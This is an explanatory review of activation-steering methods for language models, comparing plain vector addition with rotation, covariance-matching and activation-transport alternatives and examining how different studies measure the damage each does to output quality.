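# Do alternatives to adding a steering vector damage a language model's output less? The comparative evidence

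## Adding a steering vector, and measuring the damage it does

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers have used it to make models more or less truthful, flattering, toxic or ready to refuse a request. The simplest form adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state. A small addition can shift the behaviour without wrecking the text as a large one does, so a growing number of papers propose other edits that should do less damage. Whether they do depends a good deal on how one measures damage and which settings one uses to compare two methods.

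A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a direction and a length. The length is the activation's *norm*.

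A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result back, in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update as

h′ = h + attention(h)
h(next layer) = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

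This running sum is the *residual stream*. Anything we add to it at layer 20 is still in the sum at layer 28, and every layer in between takes it as input. That makes the residual stream a convenient place to steer from, but it also means a clumsy edit reaches every later layer.

### Mean-difference addition

The standard steering vector is a difference between two averages. One collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, and averages each set. With μ₊ for the mean activation with the behaviour and μ₋ for the mean without it,

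v = μ₊ − μ₋

Averaging washes out most of what varies from text to text and leaves what separates the two sets. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built each set from 500 generated responses. The first set came from a system prompt asking for the trait. For the second they either asked for the opposite trait or let the model write from an empty prompt. Steering then replaces each activation x with

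x + αv

where α is the *strength*. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. Papers refer to this same edit as DiffMean, contrastive activation addition (CAA) or simply activation addition.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of 4,096, where the first tracks the behaviour and the second tracks everything else about the text. Let the activation be x = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and the steering vector be v = (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.60. At α = 3 the activation becomes (6, 4), which raises its norm to 7.2 and the cosine to 0.83. Changing α therefore changes both the direction and the norm, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tries to separate these two effects. At α = 30 the activation is (33, 4), and the second number is only 12% of the norm,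 down from 80% before steering. Since the model rescales activations to a standard size before using them, little information about the rest of the text remains.

Real models behave the same way when α is very large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering every token position of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, makes the next-token probabilities converge as α grows to a distribution that depends only on v, not on the prompt. At α = 200, steering toward "evil" put words such as "horrifying" and "murderous" among the ten most probable next tokens, and steering toward "joy" did the same for "happiness" and "ecstatic".

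The useful range lies well below that. In a simplified model, the same three researchers showed that the probability of most tokens tied to the behaviour first rises with α and then falls, as a few tokens come to dominate. The probability of unrelated tokens peaks at a smaller α. Between those peaks, the behaviour should be strong while the model can still produce a normal range of words. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall.

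An experiment by Izawa and colleagues illustrates what happens when a steering vector is added at more than the useful strength. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct how to recycle household items, with a system prompt that already called for humour, and added a "humorous" vector at increasing strength. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for humour and for coherence.

| Strength α | Humour | Coherence |
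|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At α = 1.0, the reply still contained the recycling advice, among many film jokes. By 2.5, it was mostly the word "like", and the humour score eventually fell too because the text was incoherent. A "passionate" vector did far less harm on another question, where coherence fell from 94.4 unsteered to 91.9 at α = 1.0. For all six traits tested, amplifying the trait made the text incoherent sooner than suppressing it did.

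Values of α are hard to compare across experiments. Some researchers scale v to length 1 before multiplying and others leave it at its natural length, and the typical norm of an activation varies with the layer and the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average norm of the activations at that layer. In the toy case, adding 3 to activations of norm 5 gives 0.6. Relative strength can be compared across layers and models, but only for methods that add a vector. The strength of a method that rotates activations is given as an angle or a target cosine, which has no fixed conversion to a multiple of v.

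### What the measures of damage catch and miss

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token of a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage has a perplexity of 20. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. The two ways of using it on a steered model can give conflicting results.

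One way to measure the damage is to compute the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text. Aparin and Gaintseva use 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divide the result by the unsteered model's perplexity, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. A ratio slightly above 1 is hard to interpret. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, again in their simplified model, that for small α the cross-entropy rises in proportion to α², because a well-trained model already has the minimum cross-entropy and any small change to the model raises it. Some of the rise is also an intended effect of steering, since a model steered toward joy should give a dry encyclopedia article a lower probability.

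The other way is to have an unsteered model score the text that the steered model wrote. This measures the actual output, but repetitive text can get a low perplexity, normally a sign of better text, because it is easy to predict. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), making emotion vectors ten times stronger lowered the perplexity of text from the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B from 60.5 to 19.6, even though the text had collapsed into strings like "contentment contentment". At the same high strength, Llama-3.2 produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 1,870. Because repetition can lower perplexity, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also reports the rate of repeated phrases.

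A *judge model*, a second language model that grades the steered reply against written instructions, avoids that problem. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) collect three separate grades: how clearly the reply expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the request, and how fluent it is. They first tried a single combined question, but the judge's grade tended not to reflect a missing concept if the reply followed the request. They needed the fluency grade because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments of text that relate to both the concept and the request but make no sense to a human reader.

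With mild steering, perplexity and a judge's fluency scores can both show little damage. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), plain addition lowered mean fluency from 4.16 to 3.98 on a scale of 1 to 5 and raised the text's mean perplexity by no more than 0.3.

Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against three human annotators, who agreed with it on coherence in 91.7% of comparisons. But each comparison paired a reply that the judge had scored above 80 with one that it had scored between 10 and 30. The agreement is good evidence that the judge recognises collapsed text, but much weaker evidence about differences of a few points, and rival steering methods may well differ by no more than that. The judge's instructions also deliberately leave out accuracy. A completely wrong answer can still earn 100 for coherence, and it can get full marks for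 relevance in *AxBench* if it is on topic.

Benchmarks of general ability are meant to catch such losses. The usual one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, but it is poor at detecting broken text. In the experiments of Izawa and colleagues, MMLU scores moved by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written replies were already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly and later than coherence did. One likely reason MMLU scores changed so little is that a multiple-choice question needs only a single short answer, while in a long reply each bad token becomes part of the input for the next.

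A good result on several benchmarks does not guarantee a good result on others. Raj chose steering strengths that limited losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests to 3 percentage points. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K figure is rough because each run used 64 questions, and the drop exceeded sampling error in only 14 of the 56 settings. Even so, one could not have predicted an average drop that large from the three multiple-choice tests.

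Incoherence and lost ability are somewhat correlated. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered answers with the lowest coherence grade were correct 30–35% of the time, and those with the highest grade were correct 70–90% of the time. But the correlation between coherence and correctness across individual answers was only about 0.30, which is too weak to use one measure in place of the other.

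### One score for effect and damage

It is tempting to fold all this into one number, and the most common way to do so comes from *AxBench*. The judge grades concept expression C, relevance I and fluency F as 0, 1 or 2 each. The overall score of a reply is their harmonic mean, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, write out for SteerScope, their own suite of steering tests:

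O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with O = 0 if any of the three is 0

A reply with grades (2, 2, 2) scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2. A reply that fully expresses the concept but is only partly relevant and partly fluent, (2, 1, 1), scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the request, (2, 0, 2), scores 0. An ordinary average would give the last two replies the same 1.33, so the harmonic mean penalizes a method much more heavily if its replies express the concept but ignore the request.

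But the score has an obvious weakness as a measure of damage. A reply graded (1, 2, 2) is weakly steered and undamaged, while one graded (2, 2, 1) is fully steered with damaged fluency, yet both score 1.5. A good reply with no trace of the concept scores 0, the same as gibberish. A higher overall score can therefore mean less damage, more effect at the same damage, or more effect along with more damage. The separate grades are needed to tell which.

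### Comparing methods at equal effect

Suppose someone tests two methods, A and B, at the same strengths. In each pair of these invented numbers, the first is the share of replies that show the behaviour and the second is fluency out of 2.

| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 1.9 | 50%, 1.8 |
| 2 | 50%, 1.8 | 80%, 1.2 |
| 4 | 80%, 1.2 | 60%, 0.1 |

Methods A and B both have a fluency of 1.8 when they produce the behaviour in half the replies, and 1.2 when they produce it in 80%. At strength 2, B has a fluency of 1.2 and A has 1.8, but B also changes behaviour far more at that setting. The difference in damage at strength 2 comes entirely from the units in which strength is measured, and B could simply be A with a vector twice as long.

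A *matched-effect comparison* removes this problem by tuning each method until it produces the same change in behaviour, then comparing the damage. Suppose a third method, whose strength is an angle, reaches 80% at 40 degrees with a fluency of 1.6. It has a real advantage over A and B at that level of effect, and the comparison doesn't require converting degrees into another unit.

Comparing methods at a single matched level of effect can also mislead, because a method may do less damage than another at low effect and more at high effect. It is safer to run each method through its whole range of strengths and plot damage against effect. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) shows the typical shape of such a curve. For most of the behaviours tested, the effect grows for a while with little loss of fluency, and then fluency falls. One method is better than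 another without qualification only if it does less damage at every level of effect that both can reach. Yang and colleagues base their comparison on curves of this kind. Raj instead sets a limit on damage and looks for the largest effect within it.

How much such a comparison can prove depends on what experimenters match and what they hold fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva set each method so that the steered activations reach the same average *concept score*, the cosine between the activation and the steering direction. Two methods with the same concept score may still change behaviour by different amounts, so experimenters have to check behaviour separately, as Aparin and Gaintseva do. They should also hold fixed things such as the direction, the layer and the choice of tokens to steer. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steering a larger share of the tokens at a fixed strength increased the effect,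 and steering more of them also raised perplexity and repetition. A method could therefore seem less damaging because it steers fewer tokens rather than because of its formula.

Four families of alternatives to plain addition need to pass this kind of test. Rotation methods turn an activation toward the steering direction while keeping its norm. Affine matching applies a linear map and a shift so that the activations have the same mean, and often the same spread and correlations, as activations that show the behaviour. Transport methods move the whole distribution of activations onto the target distribution while changing the activations as little as possible overall. Capping changes an activation only when its component along a chosen direction crosses a set threshold.

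## The case for rotating activations instead of adding to them

Rotation methods start from a complaint about mean-difference addition: its one setting, the strength, changes direction and norm together, and the change in norm depends on where the activation already pointed. For a vector μ of length 1 and a strength λ, You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, write the ratio of the new norm to the old one as

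‖h + λμ‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + (2λ μ·h + λ²) / ‖h‖²)

where μ·h is the activation's component along μ. Adding 3 along the first axis lengthened the toy activation (3, 4) from 5 to 7.2. The same addition takes (−3, 4) to (0, 4), and the norm goes from 5 to 4. Two tokens in one sentence can get the same vector, and one activation comes out 44% longer while the other comes out 20% shorter.

Pham and Nguyen (2024) raised an early version of this objection in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They argued that adding steering vectors breaks the consistency of activation lengths inside a model, so an edit should treat direction and length separately. Their method imitates a rotation with a reflection, which cannot change a vector's length. It learns a boundary between desirable and undesirable activations and trains a small extra module to predict how far to turn each one. The later rotation methods don't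 need that training.

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before each attention step and each feed-forward step. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a fixed learned number. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) therefore give the same result, so the input to each step doesn't depend on the activation's length, or norm. Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that direction, rather than length, carries meaning. You et al. measured norms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the average was the same to within 1% for true and false answers at every one of its 32 layers. Rotation also has a practical advantage because norms grow from layer to layer. When adding a vector, a strength that suits one layer can be far too weak or too strong at another, while a 40-degree rotation changes the direction by the same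 amount at every layer.

Normalisation discards an activation's length, so any harm from changing the length must come from the residual stream, which adds up activations before normalisation. Suppose the steering direction is the first axis and we rotate (3, 4) halfway toward it, which gives (4.47, 2.24). Adding 5 along that axis instead gives (8, 4), which points in the same direction but is twice as long. The next layer receives the same normalised input in both cases, so it computes the same output, say (0, 2). Adding this output turns the rotated activation into (4.47, 4.24), whose cosine with the steering direction is 0.73, and the longer one into (8, 6), whose cosine is 0.80. Later layers therefore turn a longer activation less, and so contribute less to the model's final output.

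Adding a steering vector can change an activation's norm, which could damage the model's output, but this possible mechanism is not evidence that the damage occurs. The equal norms of activations for true and false answers show that steering doesn't need to change the norm, but they don't show that changing it is harmful. Aparin and Gaintseva found that seven models represent concepts mainly in the direction of activations, but that the norm matters for the stability of steering.

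### Angular Steering

Angular Steering uses a single two-dimensional plane for the whole model and rotates activations only within it. At two points in every layer, Vu and Nguyen compute the usual difference between mean activations. They choose the difference vector that is most similar on average to all the others and scale it to length 1 to get the first axis, b₁. The vectors from different layers point in somewhat different directions, and a principal component analysis finds the main direction of that variation. Vu and Nguyen then remove any part of this direction that lies along b₁ and scale the rest to length 1 to get the second axis, b₂.

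To steer an activation h, one chooses a target angle θ and splits h into the part p that lies in the plane and the remainder. The remainder stays as it is. A vector of the same length as p, at angle θ from b₁, takes the place of p:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, the activation h = (3, 4, 12) has norm 13. If the first two coordinates define the plane of rotation, the part of h in the plane is (3, 4), with length 5. Steering to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), steering to 90° gives (0, 5, 12), and steering to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12), all with norm 13. In theory, the formula always preserves the norm, although *Selective Steering* (2026) contends that Angular Steering violates norm preservation. The third coordinate, which stands here for thousands of others, never changes. Unlike addition, rotation cannot give this activation a component above 5 along b₁, because only that much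 of its length lies in the plane.

The adaptive variant applies the same formula only to activations whose component along b₁ is positive. Vu and Nguyen apply the edit to the output of every normalisation step in every layer. The edit therefore changes the input to each attention and feed-forward step, and affects the running sum only through what those steps add to it.

If we ignore length, addition is a special case of rotation in the plane that contains both the activation and the steering direction. The toy activation (3, 4) lies 53° from the steering direction, which here is the first axis. Adding 3 along that axis leaves it at 34°, adding 30 leaves it at 7°, and subtracting 30 leaves it at 172°. Directional ablation, which deletes an activation's component along a direction, gives (0, 4), at 90°. Rescaling each result to the original norm gives the same vector as rotating the activation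 to that angle. Vu and Nguyen take this as a sign that rotation is more general, since addition can approach 0° and 180° but can't go past them.

The same derivation also limits the case for rotation, because addition and rotation reach the same directions within that plane when the norm is held fixed. They differ only in how one sets the steering strength. If rotation does less damage, the reason must be the norm in the residual stream, the choice of plane, or how the rotation angle varies from token to token.

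Vu and Nguyen tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. To measure behaviour change, they scored refusal on 104 held-out requests at every 10 degrees around the circle. Refusal fell and rose again smoothly as the angle changed in all six models, though only weakly in Gemma 2 9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six.

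The tests of general ability were shortened versions of six benchmarks, with 100 questions each, run at the same 36 angles. The adaptive variant kept scores close to the unsteered level at most angles, except that Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, the models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle, but both 3B models often wrote incoherent text across a wide range of angles, including refusal phrases in languages that the prompt hadn't used. The adaptive rule brought the perplexity of the steered text, as scored by the unsteered model, back near its normal level. So a rotation that keeps the norm can still damage a small model's output, and part of the adaptive rule's protection came from leaving many activations unchanged.

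Vu and Nguyen did compare rotation with tuned addition, but only on behaviour, and they report no perplexity or benchmark scores for the tuned addition. One classifier of the replies gave the two methods the same score on all six models. A second classifier separated them by two replies out of 104 on one model and by one reply on another. The derivation implies a near tie, because for this test they rotated in the plane that contains the activation and the steering direction, and addition moves the activation within the same plane. They report that addition took much more work to tune, since it needs a coefficient for each layer and the coefficients have no upper bound.

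Vu and Nguyen's robustness test compares rotation in two planes, one fixed and one drawn through the activation. On Qwen2.5-7B, whose unsteered perplexity was 2.6, perplexity averaged 2.1 around the circle in the fixed plane and never exceeded 2.7. In the plane through the activation, it averaged 4.8 and reached 33.5. Vu and Nguyen attribute the difference to unrelated features that the second plane picks up. A simpler explanation is that an activation lies wholly inside any plane drawn through it, so steering to 0° there replaces the entire activation with a copy of the steering direction, much as adding an enormous vector would. At 90° almost all of the activation survives, and benchmark scores returned to normal only in that region. Nobody tuning addition would choose a strength equivalent to the settings near 0°. The comparison therefore makes a good case for the fixed plane, but leaves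 open whether Angular Steering does less damage than addition at a sensible strength.

### Spherical Steering

You and colleagues drop the fixed plane. Their steering direction μ is the difference between mean activations on questions followed by correct answers and the same questions followed by incorrect ones, scaled to length 1. For each activation they find the angle θ to μ and move the activation a fraction t of the way along the shortest arc, or *geodesic*, between the two. With ĥ for the activation scaled to length 1, the update is

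h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) · ĥ + sin(tθ) · μ] / sin θ

A lay summary of *Spherical Steering* compares rotation to turning a compass needle, whose length stays the same. At t = 0.5, the toy activation (3, 4) becomes (4.47, 2.24). At t = 1, it becomes (5, 0), which keeps only the norm of the original. Rotation has no built-in limit on how much it erases, and at full strength it can erase as much as a very large addition.

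A *confidence gate* sets t separately for each token. It starts from s, the cosine between the activation and μ, and computes

δ = −tanh(κs)

which runs from −1 for activations that point firmly toward the correct answers to +1 for those that point firmly away. The constant κ sets how sharply δ responds. If δ is at or below a threshold β, then t = 0 and the activation passes through unchanged. Above the threshold,

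t = α(δ − β) / (1 − β)

where α is the overall strength, between 0 and 1. With κ = 20, β = −0.05 and α = 0.6, an activation with s = 0.05 has δ = −0.76 and gets no steering. One with s = −0.05 has δ = 0.76 and moves 46% of the way to μ, a turn of about 43°. A small difference in cosine thus decides between no edit and a large one.

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. You et al. tuned every method on the same data splits. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

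| Test | Unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.2 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| COPA | 83.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 |
| StoryCloze | 74.7 | 79.0 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | 60.6 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50.8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ | 80.1 | 82.4 | 82.9 |

The paper's headline gain of about 10% comes from the first three rows. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, COPA requires the model to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and StoryCloze requires it to choose the better ending to a short story. On the other three tests, rotation leads addition by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. COPA's test set has only 100 questions, so rotation's 11-point lead there amounts to 11 questions.

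All six are multiple-choice tests, so the model writes nothing. You et al. compute the probability of each listed answer and check whether the right one scores highest. A method could do well on these tests and still ruin the model's prose. The behaviour change may also not carry over to free text. When Raj tested written replies instead of multiple-choice questions, steering toward hallucination and steering against it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

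To check open-ended quality, You et al. had the steered models answer the TruthfulQA questions in writing. One judge model rated whether each answer was true, and another rated whether it was informative. The main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. Neither judge grades fluency directly. The prompt tells the model to reply that it has no comment unless it is certain, and such a reply is true but uninformative.

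By this score, Spherical Steering beat addition on both models. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it scored 54.6, against 49.7 for addition and 48.2 without steering. The gain over no steering came entirely from more informative answers. The share of true answers barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.1%, although accuracy on the multiple-choice version had risen by 16 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Spherical Steering scored 77.8, against 68.0 for addition and 74.4 without steering. Addition raised the share of true answers from 83.7% to 99.0% but cut the share of informative ones from 88.9% to 68.6%. Spherical Steering raised true answers only to 88.0% and left informativeness almost unchanged. Addition did more damage at these settings, but it also had a much larger effect. A weaker addition might have kept most of the informativeness, so these results do not compare the two methods at equal effect.

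The two kinds of test give clearly different results as the steering strength varies on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the gate on.

| Strength α | Multiple-choice accuracy | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 37.1 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

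Every activation in this sweep kept its norm exactly. Multiple-choice accuracy was highest at a setting where only one in nine written answers was informative.

### Separating the rotation from the gate

Plain addition steers every token, while Spherical Steering as published uses a gate to skip tokens whose activations already point the right way. Comparing the two therefore tests the gate as well as the rotation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open-ended score held steady up to a strength of 1.0 with the gate, but fell sharply above 0.6 when You and colleagues removed it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reuses the gated rotation and warns that some of its own results therefore mix the effects of the geometry and the gate.

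Other work on curved paths suggests that most of the protection can come from a gate. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also moves activations along a sphere, with a gate that holds back steering on activations unlike those in its training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the gate while keeping the spherical path raised the TruthfulQA product score from 63.6% to 67.6%, but cut accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 49.5% to 0.6% and on MMLU from 61.6% to 44.4%.

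The best evidence for rotation itself in *Spherical Steering* comes from a sweep without the gate. The paper tests rotation and addition at ten strengths each, at the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and plots performance against the loss of *effective rank*, a measure of how many dimensions the activations spread across. At an equal loss of about 50, rotation had 8–10% higher multiple-choice accuracy. Its open-ended score rose over a broad range, while addition's stayed flat or fell. The appendix gives the gate's threshold for these runs as 0.999, which would block nearly all steering under the published formula, so a minus sign is probably missing. The sweep covers only one layer of one model, and effective rank describes the activations rather than the output text. Still, different units of strength can't explain why rotation's score rose while addition's didn't.

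*GGSS* (2026) compares rotation and addition using the same gate, with the goal of reducing social bias in models that take both images and text. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the choice made no difference beyond sampling noise. In Pixtral-12B, rotation reduced bias significantly more than addition, both with the gate and without it. Addition also lowered the model's score on MMStar, a test of general ability, by 6.3 points, while rotation left it intact. At the highest strength, addition made 72 of 80 replies unreadable to the scoring program, even though the result was rescaled to its original norm.

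### The CAM-Steer ablation

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare rotation with addition more directly in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* Their method, CAM-Steer, estimates which kinds of harm a request involves, mixes the matching safety directions into one, and rotates the activation of the last prompt token toward it, using a larger angle when the estimated risk is higher. They measured the share of 1,400 harmful requests that got a safe reply, then replaced the rotation with additive updates and kept the rest of the method.

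CAM-Steer first removes from the mixed direction any part that lies along the activation, which leaves a unit vector d at right angles to it. With z for the activation scaled to length 1 and ρ for its norm, the two main updates are

rotation: ρ(cos θ · z + sin θ · d)
addition: ρ(z + sin θ · d)

One control adds the vector and then rescales the activation to its original norm. Another lengthens the added vector until it moves the activation as far as rotation would.

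| Update | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 93.79 | 92.71 | 97.50 |
| Addition | 87.43 | 83.55 | 95.86 |
| Addition, norm restored | 88.00 | 85.86 | 96.64 |
| Addition, same distance moved | 92.21 | 90.36 | 97.14 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the drop from the first row to the second, which reaches 9.16 points on Llama, and read the controls as further support for rotation. But the additive update also turns the activation less. On Qwen3-8B, most harm categories allowed angles up to 150°, where sin θ is 0.5 and the additive update turns the activation by only 27°. The third row tests length more cleanly because restoring the norm doesn't change the activation's direction, and it gains only 0.6 to 2.3 points over the second. Matching the distance closes most of the gap on all three models.

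The Llama figures are also odd. No angle exceeded 45°, and up to 45° the distance-matched vector is at most 8% longer than the one used in plain addition, yet its safe-reply rate was 6.8 points higher. If the safe-reply rate is that sensitive to steering strength, a modest change in the strength of addition might have closed much of the 9.16-point gap.

The ablation doesn't measure output quality, so it is evidence about how well rotation steers, but not about how much it damages the output. Wang and colleagues do test the full method's general ability on six benchmarks, where scores stayed level or rose slightly. But no benchmark prompt triggered steering on Qwen3-8B, and only 3.78% did on Llama, so the scores for those two models come almost entirely from unsteered text.

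## The case for matching the distribution of target activations

Addition and rotation both push activations toward a single direction and do not account for how widely the activations spread. Matching methods instead fit a map from one whole set of activations to another. The *source* set comes from the kind of text we want to steer away from, such as toxic comments, and the *target* set comes from the kind we want.

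Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1, 2 and 3 in three source texts, and 5, 5.5 and 6 in three target texts. The means are 2 and 5.5, so adding the mean difference turns the source values into 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Their mean now matches the target mean, but 4.5 is lower than any target value and 6.5 is higher than any. If we instead halve each source value and add 4.5, we get exactly the target values, 5, 5.5 and 6.

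Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, argue that overshooting of this kind harms the output. Training prepares the later layers for a certain range of activations, and a constant shift can push activations outside it. A map that lands on the target distribution should keep them where the model normally operates. It should also remove the need to search for a strength. With T for the fitted map and λ for the strength, the steered value of a coordinate a is

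a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activations reach the target, so 1 is the natural setting.

The second advantage is smaller than it looks, because plain addition also has a natural strength of 1 if we don't rescale the steering vector. When T only adds the mean difference, the formula becomes a + λ(μ₊ − μ₋), which is ordinary addition with α = λ. The first advantage depends on the activations we steer resembling the source set. For example, a value of 5.5 is already typical of the target texts, yet the map above would move it to 7.25.

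### Matching the mean and the covariance

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that, of all affine maps that give source activations the target mean, adding the mean difference changes the activations least, measured by squared distance. Plain addition at α = 1 is therefore the smallest such edit if the only goal is to match the mean.

They then required the map to match the *covariance* as well, a matrix that records how widely each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. With μₛ and Σₛ for the source mean and covariance, and μₜ and Σₜ for the target ones, the solution is

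h′ = W(h − μₛ) + μₜ
W = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

where the power 1/2 means a matrix square root. For a single coordinate, W is just the target's standard deviation divided by the source's, which is 0.5 in the example above. If both sets of activations follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, this is also the transport map, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other.

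Singh and colleagues tested both maps on GPT-2 Large, a small model even for 2024. They fitted the maps to the last-token activations of sentences that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. During generation they edited the final layer's activation before each new token, but only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, scored them.

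An ablation in the appendix removes the selection rule and edits every activation. In the table, "worst score" is the toxicity of the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The output's perplexity was measured with GPT-2 XL, a larger model.

| Map | Worst score | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
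| Mean, selected activations | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean and covariance, selected | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean, all activations | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Mean and covariance, all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Matching the covariance of every activation removed most of the toxicity, more than any other method in the paper by the worst-score measure. But it raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 22.6 to 54.0, so Singh and colleagues left it out of their main results.

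A likely cause is that Wikipedia articles are rarely toxic, so most of their activations resemble the target set before any steering. The map moves them anyway, and it can move them much further than addition does. If we swap the two sets in the earlier example, the map doubles each value and subtracts 9. It moves a value of 2, which is now typical of the target, to −5, while addition moves it only to −1.5. The maps are also computed from last-token activations but applied to every generated token. Singh and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for the method's limited success.

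The third and fourth rows of results come close to a matched-effect comparison, because mean matching on all activations and covariance matching on selected ones cut toxicity by similar amounts. Mean matching did slightly less damage on WikiText-2 and covariance matching did slightly less damage to the output text, so neither has a clear advantage. The experiment included mean-difference addition throughout, but only at α = 1, so it doesn't show how much damage an addition strong enough to reach a worst score of 0.17 would do.

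Covariance did matter in another of their tests, where they trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a model's activations on short biographies. They measured the gap in how reliably it recognised men's and women's professions. With activations from Llama 2 7B, mean matching barely changed this gap, from 0.143 to 0.139, while covariance matching cut it to 0.085. Accuracy was 79.7% with mean matching and 78.3% with covariance matching. In a similar test on dialect and sentiment, the two methods reduced bias about equally. These tests show that the spread of activations can carry information about a concept, but they don't show that matching it protects the output, because neither involved generated text.

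### Activation Transport

For activations of 4,096 numbers, a covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, which a few hundred sentences can't pin down. Activation Transport (AcT), the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating each coordinate separately and ignoring the correlations between them. In one dimension, the cheapest way to transport one distribution onto another is to send each percentile of the source to the same percentile of the target. AcT approximates that map with a straight line. It sorts the source values and the target values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and fits the line by least squares:

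T(a) = ωa + β
ω = Σ ãb̃ / Σ ã²
β = mₜ − ωmₛ

Here mₛ and mₜ are the source and target means, and ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values minus their means. The paper prints Σ b̃² in the denominator, but this is presumably a misprint, since it would give a slope of 2 instead of 0.5 in the first example.

This version is *Linear-AcT*. *Mean-AcT* fixes ω at 1, so it only shifts each coordinate by the mean difference. Both versions steer many layers, and their maps must be fitted in order, each to activations produced with the earlier layers' maps in place. When used to reduce toxicity, both versions leave a coordinate unchanged if its value is outside the range seen in the source texts.

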